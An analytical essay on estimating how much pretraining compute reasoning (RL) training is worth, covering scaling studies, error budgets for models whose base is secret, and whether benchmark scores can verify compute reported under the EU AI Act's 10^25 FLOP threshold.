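Even with perfect curves, G is a single number only if the benefit is the same at every scale. Davidson and colleagues point out that one could equally define the gain as the compute saved in reaching the old score. Suppose a plain model scores 40% at 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, while a trained model scores 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 20 points with each tenfold increase. The plain model would need 10 times as much compute to reach 50%, but the trained model could reach 40% with only 3.2 times less compute.

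*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute. The gain from replacing older LSTM networks with Transformers, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 at a modest level of performance and 29 at a higher one. These numbers don't carry over to RL, because the study measured prediction error on text rather than test scores and used models with at most 29 million parameters. They do show that a G measured on one model may not hold for a larger one.

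Gundlach and colleagues also found that separately measured gains don't always multiply. A set of improvements whose separate gains multiply to 21.7 gave a factor of only 7.9 when combined. The same caution applies to SFT and RL. Each alone raised MiMo-7B's AIME score by more than 20 points, but together they raised it by only 35.

### Epoch AI's estimates for closed models

In August 2025, Epoch AI published estimates for several reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The ninefold gain on GPQA Diamond mentioned earlier compares o1 at its highest reasoning effort with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Epoch AI also estimated gains for o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3, and made the same estimates on MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME where it had scores.

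The simpler formula gives a similar result on MATH level 5. Epoch AI's scores are 68% for o1-preview and around 49% for the earlier 2024 versions of GPT-4o. At 17 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the 19-point difference is equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 13. This is only a rough check, since the reference is a different version of GPT-4o and the MATH trend is noisy.

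The OpenAI figures depend on how much compute GPT-4o took, which nobody outside the company knows. Epoch AI's earlier data on compute and accuracy list it as unknown, so the divisor in the August calculation must be an estimate. An error in that estimate would change every gain by the same factor.

The gains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet were equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. They included the benefit of longer thinking. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, the gain on Mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond.

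The OpenAI models had larger gains on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models had larger gains on MATH. A single multiplier for maths would be misleading even within this small group.

Epoch AI says its estimates may be too low because developers improve their pretraining methods over time while also using more compute. Fitting a curve across several model generations attributes the gains from both to compute, which makes the curve too steep and underestimates the extra compute needed to match the reasoning model.

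On these benchmarks, Epoch AI thought a gain of 10 was plausibly larger than the gain from the Transformer or from mixture-of-experts designs. Gundlach and colleagues' figures support this for mixture-of-experts, for which they use a factor of 2, but not for the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM they put at about 77 at 2017 compute levels. The Transformer figure is extrapolated from much smaller experiments and compares prediction error rather than benchmark scores.

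Very large gains also correspond to pretrained models that no one could build at present. Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text to pretrain a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than today's largest models, and that synthetic text would probably change how scores rise with compute.

### Why there is no estimate for an open pair

Expressing the gain as pretraining compute requires a curve relating performance to pretraining compute within a model family. This curve can be hard to fit even for open-weight pairs, which should be the easiest cases because both checkpoints are public and the compute is often known. Epoch AI had too few data points to fit one for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok. Llama had enough models but no clear reasoning version, and Gemini had no compute estimates.

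A few models from one developer are not enough to estimate how scores rise with pretraining compute, as DeepSeek's early models show. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek LLM 67B scored 21% on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with about a quarter more compute. A line through them would rise by about 200 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is impossible on a test with a maximum score of 100%. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data, and perhaps from following the answer format. With the slope of that line, R1's 12.4-point lead over V3 would be equivalent to only 1.15 times as much pretraining compute.

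Epoch AI adds that a figure for DeepSeek would be hard to interpret even with a good curve, partly because R1's training includes SFT, which some people would not count as reasoning training.

No later estimate for an open pair seems to have appeared. Qwen3 may be the most promising candidate, because Alibaba trained base models of several sizes on about the same number of tokens. An outsider could test them all under the same conditions, fit a curve of score against pretraining compute, and use it to find how much compute would match each finished model's score. For the smaller sizes, the result would still include the effect of distillation. The curve would also be somewhat too steep, because 36 trillion tokens is far more than the smallest models need, and the same compute would have produced a better score with more parameters and less text. Davidson and colleagues point out that comparing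 an overtrained small model with a well-balanced large one makes G too low.

### How the gain varies across tests

Epoch AI also looked at a wider range of benchmarks without converting the scores into compute. For each benchmark, it compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models across the available pairs. The roughly 10% of benchmarks that showed no improvement have a G of about 1. The gains on the others can't be converted into compute factors without knowing each benchmark's slope.

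The benchmarks with little or no gain include GeoBench, which tests whether a model can guess where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. Epoch AI suggests that developers find it harder to train on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and that weak image processing may limit some scores. It is cautious about both explanations. Reasoning models do better on VPCT, a test of physical intuition that also uses images, and several of them beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open questions. The 10% figure may also understate the share of real tasks with no gain, because benchmark designers prefer questions whose answers are easy to check.

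An earlier kind of RL produced an even sharper contrast between tests. According to Davidson and colleagues, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with RL on human ratings, the model's popularity with raters rose by more than it would have with 130 times the compute. On many standard language benchmarks, the whole post-training process brought little or no gain. The model improved so much on the rating test because the test measured exactly what the RL had rewarded, just as AIME resembles the problems used to train R1.

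One way to average over such differences is to use Ho and colleagues' capability number, which combines 38 benchmarks. It is 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.28 for o1-high. Dividing the difference by their average slope, k = 0.168, gives

G ≈ exp(0.51 / 0.168) ≈ 21

The same calculation gives a factor of about 4 for the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 thinking tokens. Ho and colleagues' estimates of k from three generations of Llama models range from 0.12 to 0.20. Across that range, the factor is 13 to 70 for o1-high and 3.5 to 8 for Claude. Ho and colleagues also think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so even these averages may favour reasoning models.

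## Does the gain grow with model size and RL compute?

Each gain measured so far comes from one base model and one training run. An analyst who applies it to a newer model assumes that a different base would have gained about as much and that a longer RL run would have added little. Neither assumption looks safe, although most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than today's largest.

Uplift would change with model size even if RL were always worth the same multiple of pretraining compute, because the curve of score against compute is S-shaped. On the GPQA Diamond curve used earlier, multiplying compute by 11 adds about 12 points to a model that scores 59% but only about 4 points to one that scores 30% or 90%.

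### Bases too weak to learn

DeepSeek first tried RL on two smaller bases, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models started to repeat themselves and could not use the extra reasoning. RL produced large gains when DeepSeek moved to bases with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concluded that RL from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity.

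That account gives no scores for the failed runs, and other results suggest that size was only part of the problem. DeepSeek also ran about 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths-focused base that Alibaba released before the first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B base gained 23.5 points from RL alone. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore learn from RL if its pretraining has prepared it well enough. This fits how the algorithm works, since the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, and both more parameters and more maths in pretraining make an occasional success more likely.

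Size or design still seems to matter among base models that do learn from RL. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps on maths, code and science questions, about as long as it trained R1-Zero. It also distilled R1 into a Qwen model of the same size.

| Test | Qwen2.5-32B after RL | Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
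| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 50.0 |

If Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 72-billion-parameter version, the pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3-Base took. Yet R1-Zero, the RL-trained version of V3-Base, scored 31 points higher on AIME and 21 points higher on GPQA Diamond than the RL-trained Qwen model. This comparison uses final scores rather than gains from RL, and the RL questions were not identical. But it shows that two models with nearly the same pretraining compute can score very differently after RL runs of similar length. V3-Base also has about 20 times as many total parameters as Qwen2.5-32B, though it uses only slightly more per token.

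The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the RL-trained one by 26 points on AIME. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, at 55.5%, also beat the RL-trained 32-billion-parameter model. The gain measured on a small public pair may therefore understate what a large base would gain from RL if the pair is zero-RL, or overstate it if the trained model was distilled.

### Varying pretraining and RL together

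Separating the effects of model size, pretraining data and RL compute requires many base models and an RL run on each, which would be extremely expensive with large language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* does this with chess models. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, using from 6.5 × 10¹⁶ to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They then fine-tuned the models on puzzles with written-out reasoning. This reasoning consisted of possible continuations of the game and contained no ordinary language. They then ran RL on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was correct. The 36 RL runs covered four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

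Within the range they studied, the share of puzzles solved rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of RL compute:

score = reference score + slope · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

Here C is the RL compute, C_ref is a fixed reference amount, and the slope is the number of points added by each tenfold increase in C. Both the reference score and the slope depended on pretraining. Models that predicted human games better scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.99 at the largest reference amount. In the fitted law, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the slope by 1.6 to 1.9 points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by another 0.4 to 1.4 points.

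Better pretraining therefore raised both the score and the gain from further RL, but the gain increased only on puzzles that left room for improvement. On the easiest puzzles, the models with 200 million and 680 million parameters were already near their maximum scores, so their slopes were low. Testing only on those puzzles would have suggested that stronger base models benefit less from RL.

Pretraining also affected the ceiling that RL could reach. The researchers could estimate this ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter models, because the larger ones would have needed about ten times more RL compute to level off. Across ten runs at that size, the estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with better pretraining, so parameter count alone would have been a poor guide to the possible uplift.

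There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to language models. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, need no knowledge of the world and work on problems with exactly one accepted solution. Extrapolating to larger models was also difficult within the study. When the researchers predicted the results of the 680-million-parameter models from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 points, about three times as large as when they left out any other size. Those models were only 3.4 times the size of the next largest, a much smaller gap than the one between most public pairs and a leading commercial model.

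The researchers repeated part of the experiment on text, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical pretraining. Later checkpoints again scored higher after RL and improved faster. This makes the pattern more believable for maths, though the experiment tested only one model size and a twentyfold range of data.

### What a base model's score predicts

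The chess researchers could measure how well each model had learned its pretraining data. Outsiders usually have only a base model's benchmark scores, which may be a weaker guide. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Second Run* while pretraining 801-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. They took 23 checkpoints from the run and gave each a light round of SFT on the same 6.3 billion tokens of maths, science, code and instruction-following data.

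The rank correlation between scores before and after SFT was 0.80 among 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among 10 later ones. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average base score stayed around 65%, while the average score after SFT rose from 70.5% to 72.9%. Pretraining was apparently still improving the model in a way that the base scores didn't reflect.

The lower correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The ten later checkpoints differed by only 1.2 points in base score, so small measurement errors could reorder them. With so few checkpoints, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint only once and used different tests before and after. Above all, the later training contained no RL, so the result shows only that base scores imperfectly predict the results of further training in general.

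Larger differences between bases are easier to detect. Cai and colleagues gave the same SFT data to five bases from other developers. The order of the six models by average score was the same before and after, but their gains were very unequal. MMLU-Pro was in both sets of tests:

| Base model | Before SFT | After SFT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 69.1 | 79.2 | +10.1 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 68.4 | 80.0 | +11.6 |
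| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.0 | 82.1 | +15.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 59.3 | 76.6 | +17.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.2 | 77.4 | +32.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 43.6 | 72.6 | +29.1 |

The two lowest-scoring base models gained two to three times as much as the two highest-scoring ones, and the gap between the best and worst scores shrank from 26 points to 10. Answer format probably explains some of this, since the base models were tested without solved examples. A low base score can therefore predict a large gain while being a poor measure of how well the model learns to reason.

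Two base models can also learn at different speeds. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.3% after the first 55 steps of SFT, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0%. 801-30B-A3B then gained 8.6 points for every tenfold increase in steps, compared with 3.3 for Qwen3, and finished at 48.7% to Qwen3's 46.3%.

The pretraining data may explain the faster learning. About 15% of the last 200 billion pretraining tokens for 801-30B-A3B were agent data, mostly records of agents working on programming tasks. Post-trained models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, generated many of those records. Like the synthetic data in Qwen3's pretraining, this data could make the uplift smaller or larger.

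### The curve of a single RL run

An uplift also depends on when the developer stopped training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe an RL run by a curve that levels off:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) · 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the share that the run approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

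If B is 1, a run that stops at a tenth of C_mid has made 9% of its possible gain. That share rises to 50% at C_mid and 91% at ten times C_mid. A public pair might come from any of these points. A much longer run on the same base could nearly double the uplift if training stopped at C_mid, but could add only a tenth more if it stopped at ten times C_mid.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They tested it 16 times on each of 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps, about 3.5 times the scale of *ProRL*. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results for the second half. A curve fitted to 16,000 hours of training on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, predicted the results up to 45,000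 hours.

These predictions are good, but they extend to only two to three times the compute used for fitting. They cover one model, one dataset and new questions of a familiar kind, though scores on AIME 2024 also rose steadily. The ceiling can only be guessed from a short run. The chess researchers used the straight-line formula because most of their runs ended before the curve started to flatten.

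The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. The choice of loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also changed it considerably. Other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages or order the problems, mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. The recipe Khatri and colleagues put together reached a higher ceiling than four established ones, including DeepSeek's. Uplifts from early 2025 therefore reflect early recipes as well as short runs.

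Scout reached a higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model. An updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. This is evidence that larger models end up better after RL, but it doesn't establish that they gain more, because the possible uplift is A − R₀ and a stronger model usually starts from a higher R₀.

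### Returns to more RL

Olmo 3.1 allows a comparison of a short and a long RL run on the same 32-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2025, the first 750 steps added 1.8 points and the next 1,550 added 5.6, so measuring at the first release would have captured about a quarter of the longer run's gain. The extra steps also added 20.5 points on IFBench, which tests instruction following, but nothing measurable on LiveCodeBench or GPQA.

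If compute rose in proportion to the number of steps, the extension added about 12 points per tenfold increase in RL compute on AIME 2025 and 8 points on AIME 2024. Ord's estimate is roughly similar, at 15 points per tenfold increase on AIME-style problems, which is half the gain from making answers ten times longer. He used the training curve that OpenAI published for o1 to estimate that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the improvement from making answers 100 times longer.

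Ord's straight line and the levelling curve of Khatri and colleagues are compatible, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight. If Ord's line continues, every further tenfold increase in RL compute brings the same gain until the score reaches the test's maximum, whereas on the levelling curve a model can stop improving well below 100%, as the 61% ceiling shows. Extending the line would therefore overstate the effect of very long runs unless better recipes or data keep raising the ceiling.

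### RL's share of training compute

RL compute has had plenty of room to grow because it started as a small fraction of pretraining compute. R1-Zero's RL used less than 4% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The RL experiment on Qwen3-8B used about 1% as much compute as that model's pretraining, if Alibaba's chips performed like DeepSeek's.

GPU-hours exaggerate the size of the largest run by Khatri and colleagues. With their standard settings, its 7,400 steps would process at most 0.09 trillion tokens, which would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is roughly 1% of the compute needed to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model on as much text as DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on. The largest batches and longest answers they mention would raise the share to about 5%. Converting the run's 100,000 GPU-hours at the rate used earlier for R1-Zero would give at least 15%. RL runs chips far below their peak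 speed, so a share based on GPU-hours can be several times larger than one based on FLOP.

Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3 and a similar increase from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI interpreted OpenAI's tenfold figure as referring mainly to reasoning training, and noted that such growth could not last. Once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year.

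The limit is close even from a low starting point. If RL starts at 4% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings it to 40% and a second brings it to four times pretraining compute. OpenAI and xAI have not published their starting shares, so outsiders cannot tell how close their models are to the limit. In the chess study, the best share of total compute to spend on RL rose with the budget, from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter one. This supports the idea that larger budgets justify a larger RL share, though the percentages may be specific to chess.

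### Which way early pairs mislead

On hard maths, the early pairs of base and trained checkpoints probably understate what current training adds. Developers have since run RL for longer and found recipes that level off at higher performance. The chess study and its check on text both suggest that better pretraining makes RL more productive. Zhang and colleagues found that newer models improved on hard MATH problems mainly at high compute, which is consistent with this. If so, subtracting an early pair's uplift from a newer model's score would make the compute estimate too high.

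Other changes tend to shrink the measured gain. A strong base model has less room to improve on an easy test, and one trained on reasoning models' outputs may already have some of the ability that RL would otherwise add.

The case for a larger uplift is therefore moderately strong for difficult maths and weak elsewhere. None of these studies systematically varies both pretraining and RL compute in models above 1 billion parameters, so the size of the correction is unknown. The case is even more doubtful for GPQA Diamond. R1-Zero's 21-point lead over the RL-trained Qwen2.5-32B suggests that the base model matters a lot on this test, but tripling Olmo's RL steps did not raise its score. The uplift measured on an early model is one plausible estimate for a newer model's uplift on GPQA Diamond, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

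## How wide are the error bars for a model whose base is secret?

Suppose a developer releases a reasoning model but neither its base model nor its training compute. An outsider can impute the compute from the model's score and then divide by G, the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. Both numbers can be wrong by large factors, so the arithmetic is easier in logarithms:

log₁₀(pretraining compute) = log₁₀(imputed compute) − log₁₀ G

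On this scale an error of 0.3 is a factor of two and an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

### Adding up the errors

If the two terms on the right err independently, their variances add. If the errors are related, with correlation ρ, the formula needs a third term:

σ² = σ²(imputed) + σ²(G) − 2ρ · σ(imputed) · σ(G)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the final estimate, and σ(imputed) and σ(G) are the standard deviations of the two logarithms. A positive correlation between the two logarithms reduces σ, because the subtraction then cancels part of the error.

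An error in the slope of the curve has this effect. Take a straight line with slope s that passes through a model of known compute C₀ and score S₀. For a model with score S and a typical uplift U,

log₁₀(pretraining compute) = log₁₀ C₀ + (S − U − S₀) / s

The slope matters in proportion to the distance between the corrected score, S − U, and the known model's score. If the line passes through DeepSeek-V3, which scores 59.1% on GPQA Diamond and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, raising the slope from 9 to 15 points per tenfold increase in compute lowers the uncorrected estimate for R1 from 7.9 × 10²⁵ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. After subtracting an uplift of 11 points from R1's score, the same change lowers the estimate only from 4.7 × 10²⁴ to 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

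Both terms also rise together when the questions happen to suit reasoning models, or when the base model learned from reasoning data during pretraining and its higher score leaves RL less to add. But if a developer is unusually good at both pretraining and RL, the imputed compute is too high and the typical G is too small, so the two errors compound.

### The average gain and the next model's gain

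An analyst with n public pairs can calculate log₁₀ G for each, then take the average, ḡ, and the standard deviation, v. The interval for the average gain is

ḡ ± t · v / √n

The gain of one new model needs a prediction interval, which is wider:

ḡ ± t · v · √(1 + 1/n)

For a 90% interval, the multiplier t is 2.92 with three pairs, 2.35 with four and about 1.64 with very many. With enough pairs, an analyst can estimate the average as precisely as needed, but the prediction interval never gets narrower than the real differences between models.

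Epoch AI's estimates of G cover only closed models, so they give no interval based on open pairs. The scores reported so far are enough for a rough interval on GPQA Diamond. R1 scores 12.4 points above V3, and thinking mode adds 13.8 points to Qwen3-32B and 8.2 points to Qwen3-235B. The Qwen figures compare two modes of the same weights, so they are only a proxy for the step from a chat model to a reasoning model. At a slope of 12, these three gains give an average G of 9 and a v of 0.24.

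| Estimate from the three comparisons | Factor either way | 90% interval for G |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 2.6 | 3.5 to 23 |
| Gain of one new model | 6.6 | 1.4 to 60 |

Even this interval is probably too narrow. The three uplifts have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, which sampling error alone could produce on 198 questions, so their agreement may be luck. Two of them also come from the same model family. Adding Qwen3-8B, which gains 22.7 points from thinking but was trained by distillation, raises the average G to 15 and v to 0.51. The prediction interval then extends a factor of 22 in either direction.

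Mixing domains also widens the interval. MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, can be included in the calculation because Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related its scores to training compute in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They corrected each score for guessing, then converted it into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. With a guessing rate of 10%, V3's log-odds are 1.01 and R1's are 1.53, so G is 10^(0.52 / 0.79), or about 4.6.

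| Test | Comparison | G | log₁₀ G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | V3 to R1 | 11 | 1.03 |
| MMLU-Pro | V3 to R1 | 4.6 | 0.67 |
| MATH level 5 | GPT-4o to o1-preview | 13 | 1.12 |
| A test with no improvement, such as GeoBench | Reasoning and non-reasoning models in general | 1 | 0 |

These four give an average G of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.51. For a new model on an unspecified test, the 90% interval runs from 0.2 to 110. The result depends on giving tests that show no improvement a quarter of the weight, although Epoch AI found that they make up about a tenth of benchmarks. Still, a gain measured on one test is a poor guide to the gain on another.

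### A budget of errors

Error can come from G and also from the fitted curve, which may fit the new model badly. Mertens and colleagues measured how much models differ in the score they get from a given amount of compute. They removed the average effects of release period and developer, then expressed the remaining differences as a factor of compute. Among the ten major developers they track, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. They therefore state that one company can train two models whose efficiency differs more than 40-fold. On the hardest level of MATH, the factor was 186.

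If these differences follow a bell curve on a log10 scale, a 41-fold gap corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63. A 90% interval on MMLU-Pro then extends a factor of 11 in either direction. The same calculation gives a factor of 29 on MATH. The real differences in efficiency may be smaller than the gap suggests, because it also includes errors in the token counts and noise in the scores.

The next table combines this with the other sources of error for a reasoning model whose base is secret, using an estimate read off a GPQA Diamond curve with a slope of 12. The spreads for family, baseline, RL compute and slope are assumptions, chosen to match the differences seen in earlier comparisons. For error from the questions, Epoch AI gives a standard error of 2.6 to 2.7 points for single scores in its GPQA Diamond runs, and the uplift adds its own error of 3.3 points.

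| Source of error | Basis | Standard deviation (log₁₀) | Factor either way, 90% | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining efficiency | 41-fold gap, borrowed from MMLU-Pro | 0.63 | 11 | 45% |
| Family and size | Assumed, between the 0.24 and 0.51 found above | 0.40 | 4.5 | 18% |
| Questions | 2.7 points for the score, 3.3 for the uplift | 0.36 | 3.8 | 14% |
| Choice of baseline | Assumed, 4 points | 0.33 | 3.5 | 13% |
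| RL compute | Assumed, 3 points | 0.25 | 2.6 | 7% |
| Slope | Assumed, 2 points, for a corrected score 12 points from the known model | 0.17 | 1.9 | 3% |
| All together | Independent errors | 0.94 | 35 | 100% |

Pretraining efficiency is the largest source of error, and studies of paired checkpoints can't reduce it because both checkpoints in a pair share the same pretraining. Among the errors in the gain from reinforcement learning, differences between model families matter most if the gain comes from the same test. If the analyst borrows the gain from another test, the change of domain adds a standard deviation of 0.51, making it the second-largest source of error, and the total error grows to a factor of 57.

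The factor of 35 is rough. It counts some errors twice, because the observed differences between families already include sampling error. Correlation between the errors in the imputed compute and in G would matter more. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the factor to 13, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise it to 77.

Epoch AI labels the entries in its model database with three confidence levels, each defined as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. By this scale, a corrected benchmark reading is slightly less precise than a speculative estimate. A compute estimate that needs only an assumption about how fast the chips ran usually counts as confident. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, is speculative.

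The budget also assumes that the analyst has adjusted the curve for the developer and the release date. Nobody knows the developer's efficiency well for companies that keep their compute secret. Mertens and colleagues estimate effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with standard errors of 0.66 to 0.75 in log-odds, compared with 0.07 to 0.28 for the other seven major developers. At their slope, one standard error for any of the three corresponds to a factor of 7 to 9 in compute. The compute figures in their data for leading proprietary models are also outside estimates.

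The slope is also less certain at the sizes that matter most. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of only 0.47 among the larger half of the major developers' models. A difference of one unit in log-odds corresponds to an 18-fold difference in compute at a slope of 0.79, but about a 140-fold difference at 0.47.

The age of the models used to fit the curve also biases the estimate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to 50-fold, depending on which Llama family they use to set the slope. A curve fitted to models one year older than a new model would put the new model's compute at about six times the actual amount, before any correction for reasoning.

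### R1 and the EU threshold

These errors have a practical consequence under European law. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law still presumes that it does when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, as amended to 27 July 2026). A developer can contest the classification.

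On the curve through V3 with a slope of 12, R1's uncorrected score implies

3.3 × 10²⁴ × 10^(12.4 / 12) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is more than three times the threshold. R1's pretraining and RL actually total about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP even with Erdil's high estimate for the RL, and 3.4 × 10²⁴ with the GPU-hours that DeepSeek disclosed. A regulator who accepted the reading would wrongly place R1 in the stricter class.

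A fair test of the correction has to leave out the gain from V3 to R1. The two Qwen3 comparisons alone average 11 points, which makes G about 8 and reduces the estimate to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 1.3 times the true pretraining compute. But the curve passes through R1's own sibling, so it has no error in pretraining efficiency. An outsider who knew only the final model could not draw this curve.

With the crude line through Llama 3.1-405B, the same correction gives 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 70 times too high. Even an interval extending a factor of 35 in each direction would miss the true value, since its lower end would be 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The line doesn't account for DeepSeek's greater efficiency or V3's later release.

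With the better estimate of 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the error budget gives an interval from 1.2 × 10²³ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower end is barely above 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally start to treat a language model as general-purpose. The upper end is 15 times the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale and the checker has no other evidence, the chance that pretraining alone exceeded that threshold is about one in three.

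The correction also leaves out some of the compute that the law counts. Under the non-binding guidelines, developers should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This covers pretraining, fine-tuning, and the generation of non-public synthetic data, including discarded answers. If a developer generates 100 solutions and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. A checker therefore has to add an estimate of post-training compute to the corrected figure. This adds little for R1, but it would double the total for a developer that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

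For a distilled model, a compute figure that follows the guidelines exactly may instead look far too low for the model's score, because the developer can leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their own analysis of compute because the teacher can distort the relationship between compute and score in this way.

The threshold may change, because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when advances in algorithms or hardware make that necessary. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

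### What a check can show

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), proposes inferring training compute from benchmark scores as one way to verify the figure a developer reports. It suggests this for spot checks on models clearly below the threshold. The advantage is that the regulator needs no confidential information. The study gives no estimate of how large the error would be.

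The main worry is under-reporting, since a developer can avoid the extra duties by reporting less than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a checker accepts a false alarm about one honest developer in 20, then with the error budget above it can question a report only when the corrected estimate is at least 35 times the reported figure. A developer who used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reported 9 × 10²⁴ would have about a 10% chance of triggering the alarm, twice that of an honest developer. The chance rises to 28% for a tenfold understatement and 69% for a hundredfold one.

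The method therefore works worst near the threshold, where a small understatement is enough to escape the rules. If a developer reports that a model is far below the threshold, the method can catch some gross errors. But a surprisingly high score can have innocent explanations, such as distillation, unusually good data, a long RL run or test questions in the training data. Such a score is a reason to ask for documents, though by itself it is weak evidence of a false report.

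Over-reporting is even harder to detect. A developer might overstate its compute to impress customers or investors, and its model would then score too low for the reported figure. But wasted compute has the same effect, and there is no limit to how much a developer can waste. A training run may fail partway, the data may be poor, and discarded synthetic data adds to the legal total without improving the score. In the analysis by Mertens and colleagues, GPT-4.5 ranked lower in efficiency among OpenAI's models than Llama 2 70B did among Meta's. The difference corresponds to a factor of about 40 in compute, if the outside estimate they use for GPT-4.5 is right. An honest report of GPT-4.5's compute could easily have looked inflated.

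Scores are more informative about under-reported compute than over-reported compute because efficiency probably has an upper limit. If a model scored far higher than the most efficient known model could at the reported compute, and the checker had ruled out distillation and leaked questions, the report would be hard to believe. A low score can't refute a high compute figure in the same way.

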